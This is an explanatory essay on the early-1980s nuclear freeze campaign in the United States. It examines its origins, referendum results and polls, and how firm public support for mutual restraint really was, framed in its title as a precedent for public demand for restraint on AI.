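# The nuclear freeze polls of the early 1980s and what they suggest about public demand for restraint on AI

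## What was the nuclear freeze, and why did so many people take it up?

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, put it into writing in 1980. By the summer of 1982, polls found that roughly seven in ten Americans liked the idea, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched through New York against the arms race. The two governments never agreed to a freeze, but they began to cut their arsenals a few years later. Some people now want the United States and China to slow the development of AI together. The freeze is a useful precedent for them to examine because the American public was asked over several years about a limit that would bind both its own country and a rival.

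### The end of détente and the new missiles

In the 1970s, during a period of easier relations known as détente, the superpowers negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear forces in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Forsberg recounted what happened in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*. Senators were already resisting the treaty that summer when Senator Frank Church announced that Soviet soldiers were in Cuba, where she said they had been for twenty years. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and Carter withdrew the treaty in January. Forsberg had never thought much of SALT II, which capped each side's buildup without removing any new weapon from either side's plans. She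 was amazed that so weak a treaty could run into so much trouble, and she decided that arms control needed a public movement behind it.

SALT II either permitted the next generation of weapons or did not cover it. The American MX was a large land-based missile with ten warheads, each accurate enough to destroy a Soviet missile in its silo. Specialists call such a weapon "counterforce" and worry that it gives a country afraid of losing its missiles on the ground a reason to fire them first in a crisis, or to launch on a warning that may be false. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach America's European allies but not America. NATO decided in December 1979 to respond with two American weapons: the Pershing II, a fast and accurate ballistic missile, and the ground-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies low enough to avoid radar. All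 three were intermediate-range missiles, meaning they were land-based and could strike across Europe.

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising a military build-up, and some of his officials talked about nuclear war as something a country might fight and survive. T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a reporter that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, if there were enough shovels. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told senators of a NATO contingency plan to fire a nuclear warning shot. Forsberg thought the public took a year or two, starting in late 1981, to absorb such remarks.

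### Forsberg's Call

Forsberg came to the subject by accident. She had a degree in English and was married to a Swede, and in 1968 she took a typing job at the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she became fascinated by the material she was typing. According to *Calling to Halt*, the historian Bradford Martin's chapter on the campaign, she learned there that test-ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five. By 1979 she was a doctoral student in military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her tallies of the two sides' strategic weapons had become the world standard, according to Evangelista and Crawford in *Toward a Theory of Peace*, the posthumous edition of her dissertation.

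That December Forsberg gave a ten-minute talk to about 600 activists. The peace groups were small, and their demands ranged from stopping one weapon to total disarmament. She told them to unite behind a single demand from the middle of that range and to make it bilateral. Most people, she argued, were put off by proposals that only America should disarm, and neither small technical demands nor utopian ones would move them to act. People who heard only about the horrors of nuclear war became hopeless, she said, so they also needed a concrete first step.

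The groups behind the meeting already wanted a moratorium, but only for the United States. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, records that Forsberg proposed asking the same of the Soviet Union and told the audience that the great majority of Americans would then agree with them. Earlier in 1979 she had paired the freeze with a call to end military intervention abroad, but she dropped that goal before the December speech. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Because Forsberg had cut the proposal to fit what she believed most Americans would already accept, a large majority for it in the polls is weak evidence that the campaign had changed anyone's mind.

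Forsberg's institute published the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980 with three religious peace groups, including the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee. It proposed "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" (reprinted in Facing South, 1982) and of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Forsberg wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union already had some 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more. Early endorsers included George Kennan, who had helped design American Cold War policy, and William Colby, a former director of the CIA.

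Nobody ever produced an authoritative text of the details, as the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* points out. The fullest version is Forsberg's own, in the Call and in an article for Scientific American in November 1982. Under it both countries would stop:

- producing plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons;
- testing nuclear weapons and making new warheads;
- testing, producing and deploying missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads;
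- testing, producing and deploying new types of nuclear bomber, or more bombers of the existing types.

Under the proposed freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union could keep repairing their existing nuclear weapons and replacing them with the same model. A worn-out missile submarine, for instance, could be replaced with a new one if the new one carried only existing missiles. Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or an ordinary warhead, such as fighter-bombers and many cruise missiles, were harder to deal with. Forsberg's camp suggested several solutions, including leaving the vehicles out of the freeze and controlling only the warheads.

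Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. A freeze would have been verified mainly by satellites and other remote intelligence, with some inspection on the ground. In her Scientific American article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to be complete partly because a complete halt is easier to check. If a treaty allows each side 200 new missiles, someone has to count them and argue about definitions, whereas any missile leaving a factory violates a treaty that allows none. Supporters added that cheating would gain little, because secret production would be small compared with the 20,000 to 30,000 warheads each side already had.

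The Reagan administration answered that even very intrusive inspection would give little confidence about whether warheads were being assembled, and some arms-control specialists who had defended the verification of SALT II shared that worry. The critics were probably right about this. The supporters' best reply was that hidden warheads would not matter much, which did not show that inspectors would find them.

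The other condition was parity, a rough equality between the two forces. A freeze locks in the current balance, so its fairness depends on whether either side is ahead. Supporters said neither was, because the Soviet Union had more and bigger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads in total and many more long-range bombers. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". His side's most concrete argument was about Europe. Critics of the freeze counted some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles able to hit America's allies and no comparable American ones. Supporters replied that the overall balance protected Europe too.

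### How the campaign spread

The first public votes on a freeze came from a separate effort. In the autumn of 1979, Randy Kehler, an organiser at a community peace centre in western Massachusetts, was looking for a way to discuss the arms race with his neighbours. He found one in an amendment to SALT II by Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, which called for a mutual halt to testing, production and deployment. Kehler says in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* that his group began working in January 1980 to put the idea to local voters. That was three months before the Call appeared, although the National Academies chapter says the ballot question was based on the Call. The two efforts had common roots, since people around Hatfield had been talking with Forsberg and others in the peace movement. The efforts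 joined forces that spring.

In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts approved the freeze question by about three to two, while Reagan narrowly carried the same area. Kehler said people were choosing between Reagan and Carter as leaders and did not consider nuclear arms in that choice. He called newsrooms until three in the morning and was told he had no story.

For the next year the campaign grew almost unnoticed. Kehler remembered a first-year budget of about $40,000. At a national conference in Washington in March 1981, participants agreed to concentrate on the freeze and leave aside the broader attack on American military policy that some activists wanted. That month, sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures at their town meetings, the yearly assemblies where residents vote directly on local business. A year later, 159 of 180 Vermont towns did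 so. *Calling to Halt* notes that in Cornwall the freeze was on the agenda between a new furnace for the firehouse and some land for a parking lot. Several opponents objected more to raising the freeze at a town meeting than to the freeze itself, and one retired colonel thought it "pretty silly" for a town to advise the country on foreign policy.

The Vermont votes finally drew national press coverage. Within days Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution in Congress, and new local groups formed faster than Kehler's office could list them.

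The movement's success also attracted professionals. In California the businessman Harold Willens hired media consultants for a statewide ballot measure. He added an assurance to the text that the United States would verify Soviet compliance, and he removed a passage about spending the savings on social needs because polls suggested that it might lose the measure close to ten per cent of the vote. The organisers collected more than 700,000 signatures, over twice what they needed.

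Others did much to make people afraid of nuclear war. Physicians for Social Responsibility distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about what a nuclear explosion would do to the San Francisco area, and local campaigners showed it in schools and community halls. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which ran in The New Yorker before becoming a best-seller in 1982, argued that a nuclear war could end the human species. In April of that year Roger Molander, a former White House arms-control aide, organised Ground Zero Week, and around a million people came to its debates, films and lectures. Molander gave them information about nuclear war but left the choice of policy to them. The National Council of Churches and several large Protestant denominations, however, endorsed the freeze, which helped local organisers reach congregations that had never had much to do with peace groups.

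On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, an estimated 750,000 to a million people marched from the UN building to Central Park. It was the largest protest in American history up to then. Catholic bishops, trade unionists and veterans of the Second World War walked with the usual peace groups, and Bruce Springsteen and Joan Baez performed. Kehler said it was not purely a freeze event, though the main slogan was "Freeze and reverse the nuclear arms race".

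Activists disagreed about how much of the campaign's growth they owed to Reagan. A joke in the movement was that the campaign doubled in size every time he spoke. Forsberg insisted that it was well under way before his election and would have grown under Carter too. The Massachusetts votes partly support her, since they showed that people in one region were ready to back a freeze before Reagan took office. But the campaign stayed small until the winter of 1981–82, when the officials' remarks, the huge demonstrations in Western Europe against the new missiles and then the national press coverage came within a few months of one another. That makes it hard to credit any one of them, but the timing suggests that the sudden growth in 1982 was in attention to the issue, and that much of the agreement already existed.

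### Polls, panels and referendums

Three kinds of evidence bear on what the public wanted, and each can mislead in its own way.

A national poll questions a random sample of people to estimate how the whole country would answer. With a thousand respondents, chance alone can shift a result by about three percentage points either way. Changing the wording of a question can shift it much further even when opinion hasn't changed, which is called the question-wording effect. A single yes-or-no question also records only which side people take, not the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with issues like jobs or taxes.

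Two ordinary polls also cannot show who changed their mind, because they question different people. If 70 per cent favour a freeze in March and 70 per cent in November, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a tenth of the public switched in each direction. A panel survey can distinguish these cases because it questions the same people each time. However, some of them drop out between rounds, and the first interview may itself set people thinking about the subject.

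Referendums have limits as evidence of public opinion, even though they count real votes on a fixed text after a public campaign. They cover only those who turn out, most of whom come to elect somebody. The organisers write the text, and as Willens showed, they can use polls to write it. Most of the freeze measures were also nonbinding, so a yes vote committed no government to anything and required no sacrifice from the voter. Kehler remembered virtually no organised local opposition in 1982, so many voters probably heard only one side of the case.

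Kehler also grew wary of polls. After Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles, he read polls in which a majority approved of it, nearly as large as the majority for the freeze. He thought the polls were accurate about what people preferred but a poor guide to what they would act on.

### Timeline, 1979–1991

- **June 1979:** Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II.
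- **December 1979:** Forsberg proposes a bilateral freeze to peace groups. NATO decides to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles. The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan.
- **April 1980:** Forsberg and three peace groups publish the Call.
- **November 1980:** Western Massachusetts votes for a freeze, and the country elects Reagan.
- **March 1982:** Vermont's town meetings back the freeze. Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their resolution.
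- **June 1982:** Marchers fill Central Park. The START talks on reducing long-range weapons open in Geneva.
- **August 1982:** The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution by two votes.
- **November 1982:** Voters in most of the states and localities with a freeze measure on the ballot approve it.
- **March 1983:** Reagan announces SDI.
- **May 1983:** The House passes a heavily amended freeze resolution.
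- **November 1983:** ABC broadcasts *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The first Pershing IIs reach West Germany.
- **November 1984:** Reagan wins re-election.
- **March 1985:** Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
- **October 1986:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik and come close to agreeing on deep cuts.
- **December 1987:** They sign the INF Treaty, which eliminates both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range.
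- **July 1991:** George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev sign the START treaty.

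## How many people supported a freeze, and who were they?

In the national polls of 1982 and 1983, between 60 and 75 per cent of Americans usually said they favoured a freeze. The supporters included most evangelical Christians and many people who approved of how Reagan was handling nuclear arms. Voters also backed the freeze in nearly every place that put it on the ballot, though often by smaller margins than the polls suggested.

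### The national polls

Gallup began asking about a nuclear freeze in the summer of 1981, when the campaign was still small. Andrew Kohut, Gallup's president, put support for a bilateral, verifiable freeze at "close to 70%" in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television programme broadcast the week before the November 1982 elections. He said the idea had been popular from the start and support had hardly changed since. If he was right, the campaign's growth during 1982 added few supporters nationally.

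A Newsweek poll of March 1982 had a similar result. Henry Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, his study of the campaign and the Reagan White House, that 60 per cent of those surveyed favoured a freeze and 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign for one. Those shares add up to 103 per cent, so at least 3 per cent of the sample favoured a freeze without having heard of the campaign. The real figure was probably much higher. It would be about 26 per cent if people who had not heard of the campaign were as likely to favour a freeze as everyone else.

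The gap between Newsweek's 60 per cent in March and Gallup's 70 per cent in October is not evidence of a ten-point rise in support, since Kohut saw no such rise in Gallup's own results.

The *ABC News/Washington Post Poll of Public Opinion* also included a freeze question that April, and the *CBS News/New York Times National Surveys, 1982* did so in May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), Gallup had found that over three-quarters of Americans favoured a 50 per cent cut in both countries' arsenals. Halving the arsenals goes much further than freezing them, yet it was at least as popular. Many people probably supported mutual restraint in general rather than Forsberg's version in particular.

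Two larger surveys gave more detail. Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults in person in late October and November 1982 for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which had 3.5 million members, commissioned the second survey, for which Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in mid-May 1983. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported its results.

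| Date | Poll | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1982 | Newsweek | Support for a freeze | 60% for |
| October 1982 | Gallup, as summarised by Kohut | Support for a "bilateral, verifiable freeze" | Close to 70% for |
| October–November 1982 | Gallup for the Chicago Council | Under "a mutual, verifiable freeze": stop building if the Soviets also agree, stop even if they do not, or keep building regardless | Over half chose to stop if the Soviets agree |
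| May 1983 | Gallup for the NAE | A US–Soviet agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" | Evangelicals: 60% for, 18% against, 22% no opinion. Others: 75% for, 16% against, 9% no opinion |

Evangelicals made up 17 per cent of the 1983 sample. Support was 60 per cent among evangelicals and 75 per cent among everyone else. Weighting the two groups by size (0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 75) gives about 72 per cent of all adults in favour, with 16 per cent against and 11 per cent with no opinion. The Chicago figure is lower partly because people had three options. Strong majorities in the same survey said they wanted a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree".

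### What happened to the evangelicals with no opinion

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) had taken no position on the freeze, and its Washington office wanted to know what evangelicals thought. Gallup counted people as evangelicals if they said they were born again, believed the Bible to be God's inspired word, and had urged others to believe in Jesus Christ.

Among evangelicals, 60 per cent favoured a freeze and 18 per cent opposed it. Christianity Today also gave a second figure, 77 per cent, which is the share in favour among the 78 per cent who had an opinion. An editor could use the same interviews to report that three evangelicals in five wanted a freeze or that more than three in four did. Maar cites a Gallup finding that evangelicals favoured a freeze "by better than 3 to 1", very probably from this poll, since 60 to 18 is 3.3 to 1. That ratio also leaves out the undecided,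 and a reader could easily take it to mean that at least 75 per cent of all evangelicals were in favour.

Dropping the undecided also narrows the gap between evangelicals and everyone else, because it raises support more among evangelicals than among the others, where support goes from 75 to 82 per cent. Evangelicals were 15 points less favourable in the full figures, but only between five and six points less favourable among people with an opinion. The sample included about 260 evangelicals, of whom roughly 200 had an opinion, so chance alone could produce a gap that small. The poll is therefore good evidence that evangelicals were more often undecided, but only weak evidence that those who had made up their minds were more hostile to a freeze.

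Jim Bell, who analysed the results for the NAE, thought many evangelicals were poorly informed about politics because fewer of them had been to college and more lived in rural areas. Nineteen per cent of the evangelicals had a college education, against 30 per cent of the public, and half lived in the South. That may well explain why some gave no opinion. But 62 per cent of the evangelicals were women, and 26 per cent were nonwhite, against 14 per cent of the public. Commentators generally expected both groups to oppose Reagan, so the make-up of the sample could have shifted the results in either direction.

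Bell also thought that evangelicals were treating the question as hypothetical, and would welcome a freeze with inspections but did not expect one. Seventy-six per cent of them doubted that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. This is a fair point, but it applies just as much to other Americans, since a similar share of the general public had the same doubt. The two groups differed more over what might cause a war. Only 19 per cent of evangelicals and 31 per cent of other Americans saw the continuing build-up on both sides as the greater danger, while more than half of evangelicals worried more about American inferiority. At least 41 per cent of evangelicals and 44 per cent of other Americans must therefore have favoured a freeze without sharing the movement's main reason for wanting one.

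### The referendums

Kehler's question won about 59 per cent of the vote in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It carried 59 of the 62 towns, or 95 per cent of them, even though about two voters in five said no. Maar adds that the question passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan won. If both counts cover the same towns, Reagan won all three towns that rejected the freeze.

In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont towns counted (88 per cent) backed the freeze, but a town where the meeting split narrowly counts the same as one where nobody objected. Wisconsin held the first statewide vote on 14 September. Voters there approved a call for a moratorium and reductions negotiated with the Soviet Union "and other nations", according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question*.

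Nine more states voted on 2 November. Michigan, Montana and North Dakota approved their measures. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, has full totals for California, New Jersey and Rhode Island in its entries *California Proposition 12*, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1* and *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*. The other margins below come from counts published within days of the vote.

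| State | For | Against | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | 74% | 26% | Early campaign tally |
| New Jersey | 66.0% | 34.0% | 1,250,468 to 643,780 votes |
| Oregon | 60% | 40% | 62% of precincts reporting |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | 41.3% | 169,660 to 119,453 votes |
| California | 52.3% | 47.7% | 3,871,345 to 3,528,463 votes |
| Arizona | 41% | 59% | 96% of the vote reported |

The Massachusetts figure needs some caution, because the campaigners who gave it also put New Jersey at 76 per cent, ten points too high.

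Arizona was the only state to vote against a freeze. Its measure would also have made the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*. Some voters may have disliked that, but the result doesn't show which proposal they opposed. The wording differed in other states too. The City of Somerville's election records show that voters in Massachusetts instructed their own state senator to support a freeze resolution. New Jersey's measure included a request that the government spend the savings on human needs and tax reduction. Willens had feared that a similar passage would lose votes in California, yet New Jersey's measure passed by far more than his, and the promise of tax cuts may have helped.

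The campaign called the day's votes the largest referendum in American history. They were really several dozen separate votes on similar questions, and writers have counted them in different ways:

- **States.** Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, and Time both counted eight victories in November. Authors who speak of ten states, as in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a textbook chapter, are almost certainly adding Wisconsin's September vote. That makes nine victories out of ten.
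- **Cities and counties.** Before the vote, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report listed 34 local ballots, with Washington, D.C., among them. The campaign then claimed victory in Washington and in 29 cities and counties, while Macmillan puts the number voting at 37. The Orlando Sentinel counted 39 places in all, which would fit nine states and thirty localities.
- **The lowest count.** Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, gave 28 state and local ballots and 25 victories. This is so far below the other counts that they were probably working from an incomplete list.
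- **Share of voters.** Estimates of how many Americans had a chance to vote on a freeze run from a quarter to a third. The nine November states held about 24 per cent of the population at the 1980 census, so a quarter is about right for them alone. Macmillan's 30 per cent is plausible once Wisconsin and large cities such as Philadelphia are included. A third looks generous.

None of these shares is a measure of support, because they include people who voted no and people who stayed at home.

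The campaign also announced that its measures had won by an average of 60 to 40. An average across places can differ considerably from the overall vote, because it gives a small county the same weight as California. In the three states with full totals, the average yes vote was 59 per cent, but the yes share of all 9.6 million ballots was 55 per cent, because more than three-quarters of them came from California, where support was lower.

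The campaign said in its press release, which Jagoda quoted, that the votes "confirmed" polls showing that most Americans wanted a freeze. They did confirm a majority, but a smaller one than the polls implied. If everyone with no opinion in the 1983 Gallup poll had voted no, the freeze would still have won by 72 to 28, a bigger margin than in New Jersey, Rhode Island or California. Undecided people turning against it therefore can't explain the whole difference. Voters may have differed from other adults, and these states from the rest of the country. Some people who would have said yes to an interviewer probably also voted no after hearing the arguments. California's result was close even though the campaign there had film stars in its television commercials.

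### Party, region and education

Campaigners often pointed out that the freeze won in Republican areas. Forsberg and Kehler cited Suffolk County, New York, which they called solidly Republican. They chose an example that suited their case, but it was not unusual. Reagan had carried seven of the eight states that approved a freeze in November 1982, all except Rhode Island.

A town can vote for both Reagan and a freeze even if few of its voters chose both. If Reagan takes 50 per cent of the vote and the freeze takes 60, as few as 10 per cent of voters could have backed both. The 1983 Gallup poll is better evidence because the same people answered questions on both subjects. Forty-three per cent of the public approved of the way Reagan was dealing with nuclear arms, and about 72 per cent favoured a freeze. At least 15 per cent must have held both views, which is more than a third of those who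 approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms.

Newsweek's figures from March 1982 support a similar conclusion. Sixty per cent of the sample favoured a freeze, but only a third thought the Reagan administration's policies were making nuclear war more likely. At least 27 per cent therefore wanted a freeze without holding that view.

A good number of people probably wanted a freeze but distrusted the people campaigning for it. In a Time poll taken after the November votes, 39 per cent of Americans agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, but only about 16 per cent opposed a freeze in the Gallup poll a few months later.

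No Southern state held a vote, so the regional evidence is thinnest for the South. Local results there were mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* reported overwhelming approval in Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, and defeats in two rural Arkansas counties, Izard and Stone. The freeze lost 60 to 40 in Stone. Rural voters outside the South were also divided. Montana and North Dakota approved the freeze, while Mesa County, Colorado, rejected it 53 to 47 with most of the vote counted. The small city of Kearney, Nebraska, approved it 50.4 to 49.6.

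The clearest evidence on education comes from evangelicals, who had less schooling than average and more often gave no opinion on the freeze. Education may have affected whether people had a view more than which view they took. But evangelicals also differed from other people in region, sex and race, so it is hard to be confident about this.

### The public and its leaders

In the Chicago Council's survey, leaders were more likely than the public to support a freeze. Interviewers questioned a sample of the public and 341 prominent people in government, business, labour, universities, the media, religious institutions and private foreign policy organisations. Four-fifths of these leaders said the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union agreed to stop, compared with just over half of the public. Almost all of the leaders, and three-quarters of the public, favoured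 arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

One reason may be that the leaders were less worried about falling behind. A substantial majority of them thought the two countries were about equal in military strength, compared with a plurality of the public. People who believe the forces are equal have less to fear from freezing them. The leaders were also more supportive than the public of nearly every kind of international commitment, including foreign aid and sending troops abroad, so their answers on the freeze may partly reflect general support for American involvement in the world.

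The 341 were not a random sample of powerful people, and the politicians who had to vote on a freeze were much more evenly divided. The House had rejected it by two votes that August. After the election, CBS found that 55 per cent of new House members favoured a freeze, compared with 49 per cent of incumbents.

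## What exactly had the majorities agreed to?

Most supporters had agreed to a freeze that would bind both countries, that each could verify, and that would not leave the United States behind. When pollsters described a freeze that favoured the Soviet Union, or one that only the United States would observe, support fell from about 70 per cent to 30 per cent or less. Critics concluded that the majority was much less firm than it looked. Advocates of the freeze answered that nobody had proposed one on those terms. They had a good case on mutual restraint and verification, because the campaign's proposal required both. Fairness was harder to establish, because it depended on how the two arsenals already compared.

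### How support changed with the terms

In a CBS News/New York Times poll published in the spring of 1982, 72 per cent favoured freezing the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels. Only 30 per cent would support a freeze that allowed the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). At the time, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was telling television viewers that agreeing to a freeze would invite a nuclear attack.

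Support fell even further for a freeze by the United States alone. In the May 1983 Gallup poll, about 72 per cent favoured a verifiable freeze by both countries, but only 22 per cent of the public and 15 per cent of evangelicals favoured a unilateral one, Christianity Today reported.

NBC News and the Associated Press found much the same about nuclear disarmament, which goes much further than a freeze. Their question, reprinted in Tom W. Smith's 1983 digest of poll results, *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, offered three choices, and 28 per cent chose not to move towards disarmament at all.

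| Poll | Terms | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBS/New York Times, 1982 | Both countries freeze at present levels | 72% |
| Same poll | A freeze that would allow the Soviet Union a nuclear advantage | 30% |
| NBC/Associated Press, May 1982 | Move towards disarmament "only if the Soviet Union agrees to disarm as well" | 50% |
| Same poll | Move towards disarmament "on its own" | 14% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Both countries freeze, with verification | About 72% |
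| Same poll | The United States freezes alone | 22% |

People who supported disarming alone would presumably also support disarming alongside the Soviet Union, so about 64 per cent accepted mutual disarmament in the NBC poll. Support for unilateral disarmament was therefore 50 points lower than for mutual disarmament in both the NBC and Gallup polls.

Americans were later able to judge mutual restraint in practice, after the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985. The following April, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop too for as long as the Soviet halt lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reported that 56 per cent said yes and 35 per cent said no. This was a clear majority, despite the president calling testing vital to national security, but it was well short of 72 per cent even though the Soviet Union had already stopped. Americans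 who worried more about losing nuclear strength than about the arms race were more reluctant to stop testing.

The pollster Louis Harris came closest to asking about cheating. In November 1980 he read people a statement that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting nuclear weapons, because it would probably keep its word and the Russians would not. Smith gives the result as 47 per cent agreeing and 48 per cent disagreeing. In the same survey 84 per cent agreed that it was vital for the two countries to reach an agreement, so at least 31 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have done so because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Harris never asked people to suppose that cheating would go undetected, which would probably have been a harder test.

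### Firm and conditional supporters

The two CBS/New York Times results allow a rough division of the 72 per cent. Suppose that everyone who would accept a freeze with a Soviet advantage also favoured a freeze at present levels. The public then divides into three groups:

- **Firm supporters:** 30 per cent, who wanted a freeze even if the Soviet Union came out ahead.
- **Conditional supporters:** 72 − 30 = 42 per cent, who wanted a freeze only if it did not.
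- **Everyone else:** 28 per cent, who opposed a freeze or had no opinion.

On these figures, 58 per cent of the freeze's supporters were conditional. The assumption about overlap is reasonable, since it would be odd to reject a freeze at present levels but accept one that helped the other side. Some people may have done so, perhaps because they misheard or because they wanted deep cuts and thought a freeze too timid. If *d* per cent of the sample answered that way, firm supporters fall to 30 − *d* per cent and conditional supporters rise to 42 + *d* per cent. Conditional supporters therefore made up at least 42 per cent of the sample, whatever the overlap.

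The firm supporters were firm only about the balance of forces. Many of them would probably have opposed a unilateral freeze, since only 22 per cent of Gallup's sample supported one a year later.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with answers to another question CBS and the Times asked in May 1982, probably in the same survey, about how American nuclear strength compared with Soviet strength. Forty-seven per cent thought the United States was behind, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 9 per cent thought it was ahead. Anyone who thought the United States was behind and still favoured a freeze at present levels was accepting a Soviet advantage. If those who thought it was behind favoured the freeze at the same 72 per cent rate as everyone else, 34 per cent of the public (0.72 × 47) held both views. Yet only 30 per cent said they would accept a Soviet advantage.

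The mismatch is small and could be due to chance. People who thought the United States was behind may also have been less keen on a freeze. Still, some supporters had probably not connected the two subjects until an interviewer did.

Others may have thought that the United States was behind but had plenty of weapons anyway. In an October 1982 poll for Time, 71 per cent of Americans said the country had "enough nuclear weapons to protect ourselves". That belief was not very solid. The share fell to 59 per cent in a poll taken shortly after Reagan argued for the MX missile on television, though support for the MX was also lower than it had been a year earlier.

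### Was the majority overstated?

In 1984 and 1985, NORC, the Chicago research centre where Tom Smith worked, found that question wording clearly affected people's answers. Support for more "assistance for the poor" was 39 percentage points higher than support for more "welfare", according to the NORC newsletter that carried Smith's *Red in the Morning*.

The fall from 72 to 30 per cent is evidence that support was conditional. A freeze that puts the Soviet Union ahead is a different policy from a freeze between equals, and a person can sensibly want one and reject the other. Support for a freeze between equals may still have been quite firm.

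J. Michael Hogan and Ted J. Smith III argued in *Polling on the Issues* (Public Opinion Quarterly, 1991) that the freeze majority was overstated. They compared results from different poll questions about the freeze and based their case on how much of the support depended on what a question assumed. Entman and Rojecki took nearly the opposite view in *Freezing out the public* (1993). They described majority opinion on the freeze as "stable and perhaps deeply felt" and examined how the news media helped keep the public quiescent while the government opposed the freeze. The Gallup results from 1981 and 1982 support "stable", but they don't establish "deeply felt", because a steady 70 per cent could consist of people who rarely thought about the subject.

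The best reply to Hogan and Smith is the wording that people voted on. California's measure asked for a halt "that can be checked and verified by both sides", and New Jersey's called for one that was "mutual" and "verifiable". The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution used the same two words. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a hostile Heritage Foundation paper by the analyst Jeffrey Barlow, reprinted all three. So voters who wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined and both sides could check were voting for the proposal as written. Their opposition to a unilateral freeze is little reason to subtract them from the total.

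It was also not absurd to suppose that the Soviet Union would agree. In November 1982 more than 100 governments at the United Nations voted for a bilateral freeze nearly identical to the one in the American ballot measures. NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* reported that the United States opposed a freeze and the Soviet Union "says it supports" one. But the vote did not commit the Soviet Union to anything, including letting inspectors into its factories.

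The reply is weaker on the balance of forces. None of the three texts required the arsenals to be equal before a freeze. A supporter who believed they were already equal could vote yes without worrying about this. But if that supporter came to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead, nothing in the text would keep a freeze from preserving its lead.

Barlow argued that voters in the referendums faced a simple choice for or against a halt and used it to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. Polls on SALT II give this some weight, because the general idea of an arms agreement had more than twice the support of the treaty itself. In September 1979 NBC and the Associated Press asked whether people favoured a new agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons, and 62 per cent did, with 30 per cent opposed. The same month the Roper Organization described the actual treaty, with its ceiling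 of 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers on each side, and asked how the Senate should vote. According to Smith, 30 per cent were for it and 39 per cent against.

Roper tilted its question slightly against the treaty by telling people that there was "a good deal of controversy" about it. But opinion also shifted while Roper's description stayed much the same: the treaty led by 42 to 20 in the autumn of 1978 and trailed by 22 to 42 by January 1980. Smith attributed the earlier part of this reversal to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to the row over Soviet troops in Cuba.

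Conservatives had complained about this gap before the freeze. Phyllis Schlafly's *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* attacked a Harris survey that found Americans 75 to 12 in favour of a new SALT agreement. Harris had described the agreement as a limit on the number of warheads and missiles, and Schlafly objected that he had not mentioned the lack of limits on their size or power. She was campaigning against the treaty, but Roper's results suggest she was right that such majorities were fragile.

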